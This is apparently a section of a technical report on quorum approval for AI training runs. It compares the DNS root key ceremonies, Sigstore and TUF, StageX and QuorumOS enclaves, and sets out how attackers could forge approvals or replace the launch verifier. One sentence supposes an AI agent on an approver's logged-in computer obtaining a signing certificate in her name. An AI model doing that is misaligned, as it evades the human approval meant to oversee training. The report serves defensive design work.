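PTI keeps its HSMs in safes at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Under PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), opening the safe room and activating a key takes at least seven people. An administrator and a witness open the room together. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the HSMs and to a set of safe deposit boxes. Three of seven "crypto officers" then open their boxes, take out smartcards and insert them into the HSM one at a time. The officers come from the wider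 internet community and cannot be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

Each site seems to have its own seven officers, because IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, which goes back more than ten years, lists replacement officers for the east and west sites separately.

An officer takes home a metal key to the deposit box, but the smartcard inside the box stays in PTI's building. The card's PIN offers no protection, since IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires every card to use "11223344". The officers' control therefore depends on their metal keys and on the people who guard the building.

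Ceremonies usually take place four times a year. Before each one, Verisign sends IANA a request containing the public keys for the next quarter. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the request divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own set of keys to sign. The staff follow a script on camera. IANA's page for the ceremony of 12 November 2026, *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), has the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the logs, and a copy of the signing computer's operating system with its hash. IANA also broadcast the ceremony live.

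PTI claims that if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, the probability of a dishonest group able to misuse the key is below one in a million. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%, or 1 in 266. The rest of the protection comes from the administrator, the witness and the two safe controllers, whom the calculation treats as independent. If they all answer to the same employer, one corrupt manager might be able to direct all four. Counting them as a single person with a 5% chance of dishonesty gives a probability of 0.05 × 0.0038, or roughly 1 in 5,300, which is about 190 times PTI's limit.

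### A whole key behind a quorum

PTI splits the HSM's activation data, not the KSK itself, among the officers' cards. The HSM contains the whole KSK but cannot use it without the activation data. In FROST, no device ever contains the whole key.

An attacker who extracted the key from one HSM, or installed firmware that skips the check for three cards, could sign without the officers. PTI tries to compensate for this weakness with certified tamper-resistant hardware kept in guarded rooms. With a three-of-five FROST key, an attacker would have to break into three approvers' devices.

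Keeping the KSK whole makes it easier to replace officers. If one leaves, PTI can issue new cards and change the deposit box. The departing officer takes no part of the KSK, whereas a dismissed FROST approver who has copied a share still has it.

A single device can fail, so PTI keeps encrypted backups of the KSK at both sites. Another seven outsiders, called recovery key share holders, have shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can combine their shares to reconstruct that key. This is threshold secret sharing, which also underlies FROST, although FROST signers never combine their shares. The holders keep their shares in tamper-evident bags in different places and must prove once a year that they still have them.

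Five dishonest holders could not recover the KSK without the encrypted backups, and they would need an administrator, a witness and a safe controller to reach those. PTI does not explain why recovery needs five people when signing needs three. A likely reason is that recovery can put the KSK into a new device, whereas a signing ceremony only uses it for an afternoon.

### What the device will sign

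An HSM can stop someone copying a key, but it generally cannot check whether a request should be signed. Suppose three approvers unlock an HSM to sign the manifest for a small training job, and malicious software on the connected computer submits the hash of a much larger job instead. The HSM signs that hash, producing a valid signature for a job the approvers never saw, even though the key has not leaked and all three approvers were present.

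IANA allows the root zone's key signing key (KSK) to sign only the zone's set of keys, with signatures valid for at most 21 days and expiring no more than 180 days ahead. According to IANA's *KSK Software Maintenance Procedure*, the program that validates Verisign's request and generates the signatures runs separately from the hardware security module (HSM), so someone who replaced that program could probably obtain a signature that broke these rules.

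Several precautions make this harder. People at the ceremony can check the operating system against its published hash before starting it, and staff match the hash of the request before signing. Enough officers to meet the quorum must also stay in the room while the HSM is active, so staff cannot collect three logins and then continue alone. An approval system loses that protection if it leaves a session open for a day.

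One session can produce several approvals. The file names from the November ceremony show that the signing program ran four times within about 14 minutes. The four sets of signatures appear to cover the next step of a key change, a delay and two ways of backing out. Preparing these alternatives avoids having to call the officers back if something goes wrong, but somebody else then chooses which set to use. If training approvers signed both a full-size run and a smaller fallback, the requester could pick either. The launch system could prevent someone from using both by giving the two approvals the same single-use number, so that starting one run cancels the approval for the other.

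### Four places for an approver's key

An approver of training runs can protect a signing key with something less elaborate than a vault in Virginia. In the table, "hardware token" means a small device, such as a USB security key, that signs after a touch or a PIN. A cloud key service keeps the key in the provider's equipment and signs for any account that has permission.

| Where the key is | Who can use it without the approver | Who can reset it | What theft leaves behind |
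|---|---|---|---|
| File on a laptop | Malware, or anyone with a copy and its password | Nobody can recover a lost file without a backup; an administrator can register a new key | Often nothing, because the original file is still there |
| Hardware token | Anyone who has the token and its PIN | The holder can usually erase it; an administrator can register a new one | A missing token, unless the thief puts it back |
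| HSM with quorum login | Enough credential holders acting together, or someone who defeats the device | Its administrators, perhaps with a quorum of their own | Log entries, if the thief cannot alter them |
| Cloud key service | Anyone with signing permission, including an administrator who grants it to themselves | The account's administrators | Log entries, if the account records them and somebody looks |

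Keeping a signing key in a file on a laptop is the weakest choice, because a thief can copy the file and keep signing for months before anyone notices. If the key is on a hardware token, the thief normally has to steal the token itself, and the approver will probably notice it is gone by the next morning. Malware can still substitute another hash when she signs, so she also needs a screen she can trust to check what she is signing.

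A thief who steals a login to a cloud service cannot take the key itself. The owner can cut off the thief's access, but signatures already made remain valid until they expire or the verifier rejects them. The larger risk is that if all five approvers keep their keys in one company account, a single administrator may be able to give themselves permission to use all five.

An HSM with quorum login suits an organisation that serves as one approver. For example, a regulator might want two officials to agree before it signs anything. AWS CloudHSM, which rents out HSMs in Amazon's data centres, lets a key's owner require at least two users to approve the key's use. The regulator would need to check whether such an approval covers one hash or lets the session sign anything. Using one HSM for the entire launch quorum would be riskier, because the launch verifier would receive only one signature and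 have to rely on the device to count the approvers correctly.

Anyone who persuades the help desk that an approver has lost her token may get a new key registered in her name, however well the old key was protected. A replacement key therefore needs the same identity checks and countersignatures as a new approver's first key. Approvers could instead sign with short-lived keys tied to their login, which moves much of this risk to the login service.

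### Changing the key in October 2026

On 11 October 2026, a new key called KSK-2024 began signing the root zone's keys in place of KSK-2017. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN declared the change complete four days later. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and IANA has scheduled its deletion for April.

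PTI generated the new key in April 2024, almost two and a half years before using it. The key first appeared in the root zone in January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Software that follows the automatic update rules should have begun to trust it 30 days later. IANA then waited another 20 months because it cannot update other people's DNS software, and software that checks signatures but lacks the new key stops working. In *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (July 2026), Wessels and Arends described the preparations as smooth and predictable. They work for Verisign and ICANN, the organisations making the change, but the outcome in October largely supports their description.

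A company with one cluster could replace its launch verifier's trust root in a day. Replacing it on chips in many countries would be more like changing the DNS root key, since some owners would forget to update and others would not want to.

Keys also depend on the companies that make HSMs. IANA generated a key called KSK-2023 that never entered service. A year later it introduced a different HSM model, and ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) confirms that Thales Luna devices now hold KSK-2024. IANA probably abandoned the earlier key because of the hardware change. A training quorum that expects to last ten years should decide early how it would switch HSM suppliers.

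### When the quorum cannot meet

In February 2020, a faulty lock delayed a ceremony in El Segundo by about three days, to 16 February, even though the officers were available. Staff found the fault during maintenance the day before the ceremony was due. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, said it had disabled access to one of the safes. Davies, PTI's president, considered moving the ceremony to Culpeper, which has a complete replica of the facility. The Register (2020) reports that a locksmith instead spent two working days drilling out the lock.

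The delay did no apparent harm because the ceremony was preparing signatures for April to June. PTI builds in this margin deliberately. If it discovered at a ceremony that the KSK was lost, Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures.

Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four of them sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who acted as surrogates. ICANN's board approved the plan, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three. Domain Incite (2020) reports that without a ceremony, signature checking would have begun to fail in July. The officers had consented, but the staff they were supposed to check had everything needed to use the KSK during that ceremony.

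Staff can also proceed without the metal keys. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers cannot attend and signatures are about to expire, staff may film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes and then sign. The PIN is published, so it would not stop them. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), a committee of members from PTI and ICANN decides whether to start the emergency procedures. The operator can therefore decide when its own quorum stops applying, and the main restraint is the film and written statements.

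If neither site is usable, staff may create a temporary KSK in an HSM elsewhere. In one respect this is safer than drilling the boxes, which gives access to a key that DNS software already trusts, because the software will not accept the temporary key until operators install it or an existing key signs it.

The DNS needs an exception like this because its signatures expire, and without new ones, name lookups would eventually fail for anyone who checks the signatures. A training run can usually wait, but at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, leaving 8,000 accelerators idle for a week costs about $2.7 million. Managers will therefore want a way to proceed when three approvers are on holiday.

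Appointing deputies is better than lending keys. Each deputy should have a separate key, so that the record names the person who signed, and the verifier should count an approver and her deputy as one signer. The extra keys still increase the risk from theft. If each of ten keys has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, there is about a 0.8% chance that a thief could act for at least three of five approvers, compared with 0.12% without deputies. Accepting a deputy's key only during a recorded absence would remove much of the extra risk, provided the deputy cannot record the absence.

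A quorum that uses a signature list rarely needs recovery shares. If one approver loses a token, the others can register a new one without restoring the old key. But if three of five lose theirs, the remaining two cannot approve the replacements. A separate recovery group, perhaps seven outsiders of whom five must agree, could then register new approvers but not approve jobs. Since its members could register their friends, the system should notify every existing approver and wait a week before making the change.

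An emergency override needs at least as much protection as the quorum it replaces. If a launch requires three signatures but two executives can declare an emergency and start any job, an attacker will target the executives. Requiring a film or a report afterwards may deter an employee who fears being fired, but it won't stop someone using stolen credentials. The safest override for a training cluster would only stop jobs. If the company insists on an override that can start jobs, it could require four of the five approvers or their deputies, announce each use to all of them, limit the job to a few hours, and keep uses rare, since an override used every month becomes the normal approval process.

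## Signing with identities and replaceable keys: Sigstore and The Update Framework

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses a new key for each signature and ties it to the signer's login. Its users therefore don't have to keep a key, whereas the DNS root key's officers have to look after the same metal keys for years.

### From login to signature

Suppose Alice, one of five approvers, wants to sign a job manifest. Sigstore's developers had software releases in mind, but a manifest is also a file, so the steps would be much the same. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes them in this order:

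1. Alice logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or her employer's login service. The provider gives her signing program a token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The program creates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate linking that public key to Alice's account. The certificate is valid only briefly, and Fulcio records it in a public log.
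3. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a separate log, which records them and returns a signed timestamp.
5. The verifier checks that the certificate came from Fulcio, names Alice's account and appears in Fulcio's log. It checks the signature, then uses Rekor's timestamp to confirm that she signed before the certificate expired.

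For a three-of-five rule, the verifier would repeat the last step for each approver and count the results.

Someone who steals Alice's laptop a month later won't find a signing key on it. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the private key exists only in memory and never reaches the disk or Sigstore's servers. The company can also stop Alice from signing by closing her account, since she then can't get a new certificate. By contrast, her hardware token would keep producing valid signatures until every verifier learned that the company had revoked the token's key.

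The timestamp makes approvals harder to backdate than in EP-QUORUM, where the time of an approval comes from the signer's device or the approval service. With Sigstore it comes from Rekor, so a thief who took over Alice's account on Thursday would need Rekor's help to date an approval to Monday. However, Sigstore warns that Rekor's operator could fake times, much more easily over short periods than over long ones.

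### Whoever controls the logins

Sigstore can't distinguish Alice from someone who has logged in as Alice. The threat model lists what an attacker could sign after taking over each part of the system. For a training quorum, those takeovers would have the following consequences.

| What the attacker controls | Whose approvals the attacker can create |
|---|---|
| Alice's account | Alice's |
| The company's login service | Those of every approver who logs in through it |
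| Fulcio | Anyone's, through any login service |
| Sigstore's root keys | Anyone's, if the attacker can also feed the verifier false data |

The company's login service is probably the biggest danger to a launch quorum. One of its administrators might reset three approvers' passwords, log in as each of them and sign. The three signatures would have different names and keys, so they would pass EP-QUORUM's checks for distinct people and distinct keys. A shared login service therefore removes the benefit of independent keys, just as keeping all five keys on one server would.

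A designer can reduce this risk by limiting how many approvers share a login service. Under a three-of-five rule, no service should cover more than two of the five approvers, so they need at least three services. For instance, an outside auditor could log in through the auditor's own firm. The approval policy must then specify each approver's service as well as their account, which is possible because Sigstore's certificates contain both.

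Fulcio would still be a single point of failure. The company could require at least one of the three signatures to come from a hardware token whose public key the verifier already knows. Someone who controlled Fulcio could then forge two approvals, but for the third they would need to steal a token or persuade its owner to sign.

Sigstore recommends protecting every account with a second login factor, such as a security key, but notes that the login protocol gives no way to check whether an account has one. A company can enforce a second factor on its own service, but it would have to take the auditing firm's word that the auditor's account has one.

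Automated systems can also log in to Sigstore and sign under their own identities, so the policy should list only accounts that belong to people. Even then, an AI agent working on Alice's computer while she is logged in might be able to get a certificate in her name. A token that she has to touch gives better protection against this.

### What a transparency log detects

Fulcio's and Rekor's records are transparency logs, which let outsiders detect whether the operator has deleted or changed an entry. Rekor does this with a Merkle tree, a structure that hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. For four entries, e1 to e4, this final hash is roughly

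`head = H( H(H(e1) ‖ H(e2)) ‖ H(H(e3) ‖ H(e4)) )`

If the operator changes e1, the head changes, and anyone who saved the old head can see the mismatch. To prove that e3 is in the log, the operator supplies H(e4) and the combined hash of e1 and e2, which the verifier uses with e3 to calculate the head. The proof grows slowly with the log, and for a million entries it needs only about 20 hashes.

An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show the version with a forged approval only to the launch verifier. Programs called monitors look for this by comparing the heads they have received. If an attacker controls the log and all its monitors, nobody gets a warning.

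A log can also reveal that someone else has signed in Alice's name. The verifier rejects certificates that aren't in Fulcio's log, so a thief who uses her account has to leave an entry there. Login services don't normally provide such a record, which Sigstore gives as one reason for having a certificate authority instead of relying on the login provider alone. But Fulcio doesn't search its log for suspicious certificates, so Alice, or a program working for her, has to notice an entry that she didn't make.

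The log can't stop the launch, because a forged approval enters it like a genuine one and the verifier treats the entry as a reason to accept the signature. If a monitor checks the log every hour and the job starts a few seconds after the third signature, Alice will probably learn of the forgery while the job is running. She could then order a stop, but nobody can undo the work already done, and a thief may already have copied a partly trained model.

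A waiting period would give Alice a chance to intervene. The launch system could hold each approved job for 24 hours and notify all five approvers of the signatures it had received, letting any of them cancel a signature made in their name. The cluster can do other work in the meantime. The notices shouldn't depend on the same login service as the signatures, because a thief who had taken over Alice's account might delete the email.

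Competitors could also see from Sigstore's public logs who was approving training runs and when. A company can avoid this by running its own Fulcio and Rekor, and Petrov (2026) describes how to set this up in an isolated environment. But then the company operates the log that is supposed to expose its own misconduct. It should at least send every new log head to someone outside the company, such as the auditor, so that executives can't rewrite the record unnoticed after a reckless run.

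### Signing finished models

Developers already use Sigstore to sign AI models. In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a model-signing library produced with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

A model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately would let someone combine genuine files from different versions. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the library prevents this by hashing each file, listing the names and hashes in a manifest, and signing the manifest. In Red Hat's example, verification fails after one configuration file is deleted from a signed model.

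The same format would suit a training job's dataset, which may be much larger than a model. At an assumed one gigabyte a second, one machine would need almost 28 hours to hash 100 terabytes, but 100 machines hashing different files could finish in about 17 minutes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends hashing files in parallel and splitting extremely large files into portions. It also recommends checking a model immediately before loading it, and a launch system should do the same with training data.

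The model validation operator applies such a check on Kubernetes, widely used software for running jobs on a cluster. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an alpha version. An administrator specifies where the model is and whose signature it should have. When someone submits a job with a certain label, the operator adds a small program to verify the model before anything else in the job runs. If verification fails, the job doesn't start.

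This is close to what a launch verifier has to do, but the operator checks only jobs that have the label. A user could presumably avoid the check by leaving the label off, unless another rule rejects unlabelled jobs. A launch verifier would have to check every large job by default.

None of these tools requires several distinct approvers by default. Red Hat's verification command names one expected signer, as does the operator's example configuration. CoSAI's guidance tells organisations to decide which identities they trust, but it doesn't propose a quorum. The signature envelope can hold more than one signature, so a designer could extend the format, but they would still have to write the rule that counts distinct approvers.

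They also protect a model after training. A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since signing, but it doesn't show whether anyone agreed to the training run. To approve a run, the approvers would have to sign a job manifest before launch, and the operator would have to check that manifest instead of a model.

A company could still use model signing during an approved run to check saved progress before a restart. CoSAI also describes signed claims about how a model was made and from what inputs. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signing format, plans to add details such as training data sources and hardware. An auditor could compare these details with the approved manifest. A mismatch would be evidence that the company had run a different job, but a match would be only as reliable as the system that recorded the details.

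### StageX counts to two

StageX, an open-source project that publishes software packages, uses a small quorum for its everyday releases. According to *Decentralized Multi-Sig Signing*, part of a set of documentation about the project, at least two of its eight maintainers must sign each package before release. If any package has only one signature, the whole release fails.

Each StageX maintainer builds the package from source on their own machine and signs only if the result has the same hash as the others' builds. An attacker who has infected one maintainer's computer may produce a malicious package there, but a second maintainer will get a different hash and won't sign. The signing key must be on a smartcard or in a similarly isolated setup, and the rules require a physical touch for each signature.

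Although approvers can't repeat a six-week training run before they approve it, two of them could each build the training program from its source code, hash the datasets and compare the results with the manifest. They would then know that the manifest described the code they had reviewed, without relying on the requester's computer.

StageX's documented release check counts the files in a folder of signatures and stops if there are fewer than two. A separate signing script prevents a maintainer from signing the same package twice, but the published code for the count doesn't check whether the files contain valid signatures or come from different people. Someone who could write to the folder without using the signing script might therefore pass the count by adding any second file. A user who verified both signatures would catch this, but a launch verifier has to verify each signature and compare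 the signers itself.

As with two-person access to model weights, a larger pool of signers helps an attacker. If each of the eight keys had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure, and perhaps too high for smartcards), the chance that at least two would be stolen is about 5.7%. If any one maintainer could publish a release alone, a single stolen key would be enough, and the chance of that is about 34%. The two-of-eight rule is therefore much safer than letting any maintainer sign alone, but still slightly easier to defeat than a single key with the same 5% risk.

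### Changing the keys a verifier trusts

Approvers leave, lose their tokens and change employers, so the verifier needs a safe way to accept a new list of approvers. The Update Framework (TUF) is a set of rules for distributing software and keys in a way that can stay secure even if some of the keys are stolen. Sigstore uses it to tell verifiers which keys belong to Fulcio and Rekor.

TUF starts from a root file, which lists trusted keyholders and how many of them must sign. The root file also specifies who may sign a second file, called targets, which contains or identifies what the verifier should trust. For Sigstore, this includes Fulcio's certificate and Rekor's public key. In a launch system, the targets file could contain the list of approvers. A small company might use the same five people as keyholders and approvers.

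To replace a keyholder, the group issues a new root file. Under TUF's rules, the verifier accepts it only if enough of the old keyholders and enough of the new ones have signed it. If S is the set of people whose valid signatures appear on the new file, the conditions are

`|S ∩ Old| ≥ m(old)   and   |S ∩ New| ≥ m(new)`

where the vertical bars mean the number of people in a set. A person who belongs to both groups counts towards both totals.

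Suppose version 7 of the root file lists Alice, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Emma, and requires signatures from any three of them. Dev and Emma are leaving, and Farah and George will replace them. Version 8 lists Alice, Ben, Chloe, Farah and George, again with a threshold of three.

| Who signs version 8 | Old keyholders | New keyholders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Ben, Chloe | 3 | 3 | Accepted |
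| Alice, Ben, Dev | 3 | 2 | Rejected |
| Alice, Ben, Dev, Farah | 3 | 3 | Accepted |
| Alice, Farah, George | 1 | 3 | Rejected |

Requiring a quorum of the old keyholders prevents a takeover. Farah and George can't appoint themselves with Alice's help, because only one of the three is an existing keyholder. Requiring three signatures from the new list also prevents a lockout, because it shows that at least three of the new keys work. Without this check, the old group could mistakenly list keys that nobody had, and the new group might never be able to sign anything.

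In the first row of the table, Farah and George haven't signed, so the file could contain the wrong public key for either of them. A training quorum should require every new member to sign, even when TUF doesn't.

Replacing people one at a time, before they leave, is safer because any three of the four continuing members can approve the change. If Dev and Emma have already left and destroyed their keys, Alice, Ben and Chloe must all sign. If Chloe then loses her token before signing, the other two can't replace anyone.

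A verifier that has been offline can catch up by checking each version against the one before it. A cluster that last saw version 5 would install versions 6, 7 and 8 in order. In the DNS root key change, by contrast, software that missed the new key could stop working. But the cluster still trusts the version 5 keyholders until it has caught up, so any three of them who kept their keys could give it a false version 6. Former keyholders should therefore erase their keys in front of a witness.

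An attacker might also block updates so that a dismissed approver stays on the list. TUF deals with this by having an automated key repeatedly sign a short-lived timestamp file that identifies the latest data. A Sigstore (2025) status page generated on 27 March 2025 shows a timestamp file due to expire seven days later. A launch verifier should refuse new jobs once its timestamp file expires. The limit could be shorter than Sigstore's, perhaps an hour, because no person has to sign the file. Someone who stole the automated key could help hide a new approver list but couldn't write one.

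### Sigstore's own keyholders

According to the March 2025 page, Sigstore's root file and targets file each need signatures from three of five keyholders: Dan Lorenc, Marina Moore, Santiago Torres-Arias, Bob Callaway and Joshua Lock. An older copy of Sigstore's *root-signing* documentation records one replacement, in July 2022, when Lock took over from Luke Hinds. The other four stayed, so any three of them could have met both parts of TUF's rule.

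Sigstore's first root file had no earlier version to check it against. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes the plan for creating it. Five people from different companies and regions would generate keys on hardware tokens during a live stream, publish the public keys for viewers to check, and all sign the file. Anyone who installs the first approver list on a training cluster can likewise choose whom the verifier trusts, so a company should install the list in front of the approvers.

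Sigstore's keyholders keep their tokens with them, while the DNS officers' smartcards stay in a guarded safe. According to Sigstore's manual, keyholders can expect two or three planned signing events a year, plus emergencies, and should take the token on long trips or warn the others that they will be away. They review the proposed change online and then sign it from wherever they are. Remote signing makes it far easier to gather a quorum, but nobody else is in the room to notice if a keyholder hasn't read the change or is signing under threat.

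Companies that run their own Sigstore don't automatically get a similar quorum. *Bring-your-own sTUF with TUF*, a Sigstore tutorial on private installations, "air-gaps" the root key by putting it in a different folder on the same computer. It does this for simplicity and points to a proper ceremony with hardware tokens as an alternative. A company that copied the example into a real system would have a root key that one intruder could steal.

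### Protecting the approver list

Changing the approver list should be at least as hard as launching a job, for the same reason that a FlexHEG chip's update quorum should be at least as large as its launch quorum. TUF lets a designer set different thresholds for different files, so a root file could require three signatures for changes to itself but only one for the targets file. With those thresholds, if the approver list were in the targets file, a single keyholder could add three friends to the list, who could then approve any job.

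There is a good argument for requiring more signatures to change the list than to launch a job. Three stolen signatures on a manifest start one job, but on a new list they could remove every honest approver and authorise jobs indefinitely. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, as assumed earlier, requiring four of five keyholders instead of three to change the list would cut a thief's annual chance of doing so from about 1 in 860 to 1 in 33,000.

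But a higher threshold would make it harder for honest keyholders to change the list too. If each keyholder also had an independent 5% chance of losing their key, there would be about a 2.3% chance of losing at least two, which would block changes under a four-of-five rule. The three-of-five rule would block changes only if at least three keys were lost, which has about a 0.12% chance. A company could accept the higher risk if it had a separate recovery group, or it could keep the lower threshold and wait a week before each addition took effect. Removals would have to take effect at once, in case a key such as Alice's was stolen, and they must not lower the number of signatures that a launch requires.

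Sigstore users sign with ordinary logins, while the people who decide which services to trust use offline hardware keys. The same arrangement would suit training approvals. An AI developer could let approvers sign individual manifests through their logins but require hardware tokens for any change to the approver list. An attacker who took over the login service could then forge approvals only in the names of existing approvers, and the keyholders could remove those accounts without needing the login service.

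## Enclaves that run only quorum-approved software: QuorumOS

Protecting the approver list doesn't help if an administrator can replace the launch verifier with a program that doesn't check the list. Turnkey, a company that manages private keys for cryptocurrency businesses, has a similar problem. Its software can transfer customers' money, so no single engineer should be able to change it. To prevent this, Turnkey uses QuorumOS, a small open-source operating system. One group of people must sign a description of a program before QuorumOS accepts it, and a second group holds shares of a secret key that the program needs for its work.

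The signed description closely resembles a job manifest, but it covers a service that runs indefinitely rather than a training job. Nearly all the public information about QuorumOS comes from its vendor, Turnkey, so the account below rests largely on Turnkey's claims. According to Turnkey's *Verifiable Foundations* (2025), the company had already used the system for more than two years. Turnkey also offers QuorumOS to customers through a cloud service, which was still in private beta in July 2026.

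### What an enclave can prove

QuorumOS runs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that Amazon rents out. An enclave shares a physical machine with an ordinary server, called the host, but the host's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter the enclave's memory. The enclave has no disk or network connection, only a channel to the host. It gets the time and its random numbers from Amazon's hardware, so the host cannot simply turn back the enclave's clock.

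When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The enclave can then request an attestation containing those hashes and a few other values.

| Value in the attestation | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Image hash (PCR0) | The exact version of QuorumOS |
| Host role hash (PCR3) | The AWS role of the host, and so whose account it belongs to |
| Manifest hash | The description of the program, which Turnkey calls a QOS manifest |
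| Temporary public key | This particular enclave, which created the key after starting |

A chain of certificates connects the attestation's signature to Amazon's root certificate. Amazon's hardware measures QuorumOS, but QuorumOS supplies the manifest hash. A modified QuorumOS could therefore report the hash of an approved manifest while running something else. Its image hash would be different, so anyone verifying an attestation has to check both hashes against the expected values.

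### From approval to a running program

The QOS manifest contains the program's hash, its settings, the expected hash of QuorumOS, and the members and threshold of each group. Turnkey calls the people who approve manifests the manifest set, and the people who hold key shares the share set. A new program starts like this:

1. Members of the manifest set review the QOS manifest and sign it. In Turnkey's example, two of three engineers must sign.
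2. The host starts an enclave with a generic copy of QuorumOS and sends it the program, the manifest and the signatures.
3. QuorumOS compares the program's hash with the manifest and counts the signatures. If both checks pass, it creates the temporary key and waits.
4. Each share holder obtains an attestation from the enclave and compares it with the manifest they have reviewed. If it matches, they encrypt their share with the enclave's temporary public key and send it.
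5. Once enough shares arrive, QuorumOS reconstructs the secret key, which Turnkey calls the Quorum Key, and starts the program.

The encryption in step 4 prevents an attacker from collecting shares with an old attestation, because only the enclave that created the temporary key can decrypt them.

Turnkey's own staff sign manifests and decrypt shares on offline computers with hardware keys, and transfer the files on SD cards. Customers can instead let Turnkey keep their operators' keys in its enclaves. This is more convenient, but if Turnkey hosts every key, every member of both groups depends on one company and its login system.

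### What each group could do alone

The people best able to review code are not always the best people to guard a key. According to *QuorumOS*, Turnkey's guide to the source code, an organisation can divide these responsibilities between two groups, the manifest set and the share holders. The share holders can rely on the manifest set's approval instead of repeating the whole review.

If the manifest set approved a malicious program, the program would start without the Quorum Key and could not use anything the key protects. The share set has more power. Turnkey intends the key to exist only inside enclaves, but if enough share holders keep their own keys, they could decrypt their shares and rebuild the Quorum Key on an ordinary laptop, without an approved program. Hosted keys make this harder because, according to Turnkey, the unencrypted shares never leave its enclaves.

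Key forwarding also gives the manifest set more power than the five steps suggest. It lets a running enclave pass the Quorum Key to a new one without the share holders. Turnkey uses it because Amazon may take back a machine with two minutes' warning, and Turnkey doesn't want to involve the share holders every time. According to the documentation of *qos_core 0.7.0*, one of QuorumOS's code packages, the running enclave checks that the new one has a valid attestation, the same manifest set, enough signatures and the same host role. It also refuses a manifest with a lower version number than its own, but it does not require the new enclave to run the same program.

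A dishonest quorum of the manifest set could therefore approve a program that leaks the Quorum Key. If its members could also start an enclave in the company's AWS account, a running enclave would give that program the key without involving any share holder.

Turnkey has been inconsistent about whether each new deployment on its cloud service needs fresh shares. In July 2026, *Manifest sets and share sets* said that it did. At the end of August, Turnkey's Mostov wrote in *Trusted Execution Environments are secure* that the key carries forward automatically when a quorum approves an upgrade. By November, Turnkey had removed the July statement, and its example of an upgrade mentioned approvals only from the manifest set. A customer who wants share holders to check each new version should confirm that the service still allows this.

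### Rebuilding the program from source

People can read source code, but a computer runs a binary, which a compiler produces from the source. An approver who signs the binary's hash needs a way to check that the binary came from the code she read.

Compiling the code herself may not settle the question, because the date, the folder name or the number of processor cores can change the binary even when the source is identical. If her hash differs from the official one, the cause might be a harmless timestamp or a back door, and she would have to trust whoever ran the official build.

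A reproducible build removes these accidental differences, so the same source always produces the same bytes. The maintainers of StageX, the package project with the two-of-eight signing rule, rely on this when they compare their builds. If the approvers of a launch verifier each built it and compared the results, an attacker who had taken over the official build machine would also have to tamper with each approver's computer.

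The compiler could also be malicious. Developers usually build each version of a compiler with an earlier one, so a back door could pass from version to version. Turnkey builds its software with StageX, which it says it created. StageX starts with a 190-byte program, small enough for people to inspect, and builds a series of increasingly capable compilers from it.

In its offline procedure, Turnkey tells members of the manifest set to rebuild the program before they sign. According to Turnkey's *Quorum deployments*, the staff who hold shares also rebuild each new release and compare the result with the attestation. Customers may be less careful, since Turnkey's approval tool displays the program's hash but an approver can accept it without compiling the program.

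Matching builds don't show that the source is safe, since two honest people who compile the same malicious code will get the same malicious program. Reproducible builds also suit a launch verifier better than a training job. The verifier can be small, with few dependencies, while training code normally relies on large libraries, including some that NVIDIA distributes only as binaries. Approvers can record the hash of such a library, but they can't rebuild it from source.

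### Who can replace the verifier

If the launch verifier ran on QuorumOS, several people and companies could try to change what it does. Attestation would expose only some of these changes.

| What changes, or who acts | Does attestation expose it? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Yes, because the manifest hash changes | Share holders, and anyone who receives the attestation and manifest |
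| Operating image | Yes, because the image hash changes | The same people, if they know the correct hash |
| Build system | Not by itself, because attestation identifies the binary but not its source | Anyone who rebuilds the source and compares hashes |
| Approver list | Yes, if the list is in the manifest | Share holders and running enclaves, which can compare it with the old list |
| Host administrator | Yes for different software, but not for blocked messages or false input | Anyone checking the attestation |
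| Cloud provider | No, if Amazon signs a false attestation | Nobody outside Amazon |
| Hardware maker | No, if the hardware reports false measurements | Probably nobody, unless researchers find the flaw |

An enclave starts with a generic copy of QuorumOS, which has no list of approvers and reads one from the manifest it is about to check. As Turnkey describes the process, an attacker who controlled the host could write a manifest naming three of their own keys as the manifest set, sign it with those keys and start any program. Turnkey says an enclave refuses an unapproved manifest even if an attacker has compromised the surrounding infrastructure. The enclave does refuse a manifest with too few signatures from the people it lists, but it can't tell whether they are the right people.

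The attacker's program would still lack the Quorum Key. Because the manifest lists the wrong approvers, share holders should refuse to release their shares, and a running enclave would not forward the key. This protection depends on share holders getting the correct list of approvers from somewhere other than the manifest, as EP-QUORUM also requires.

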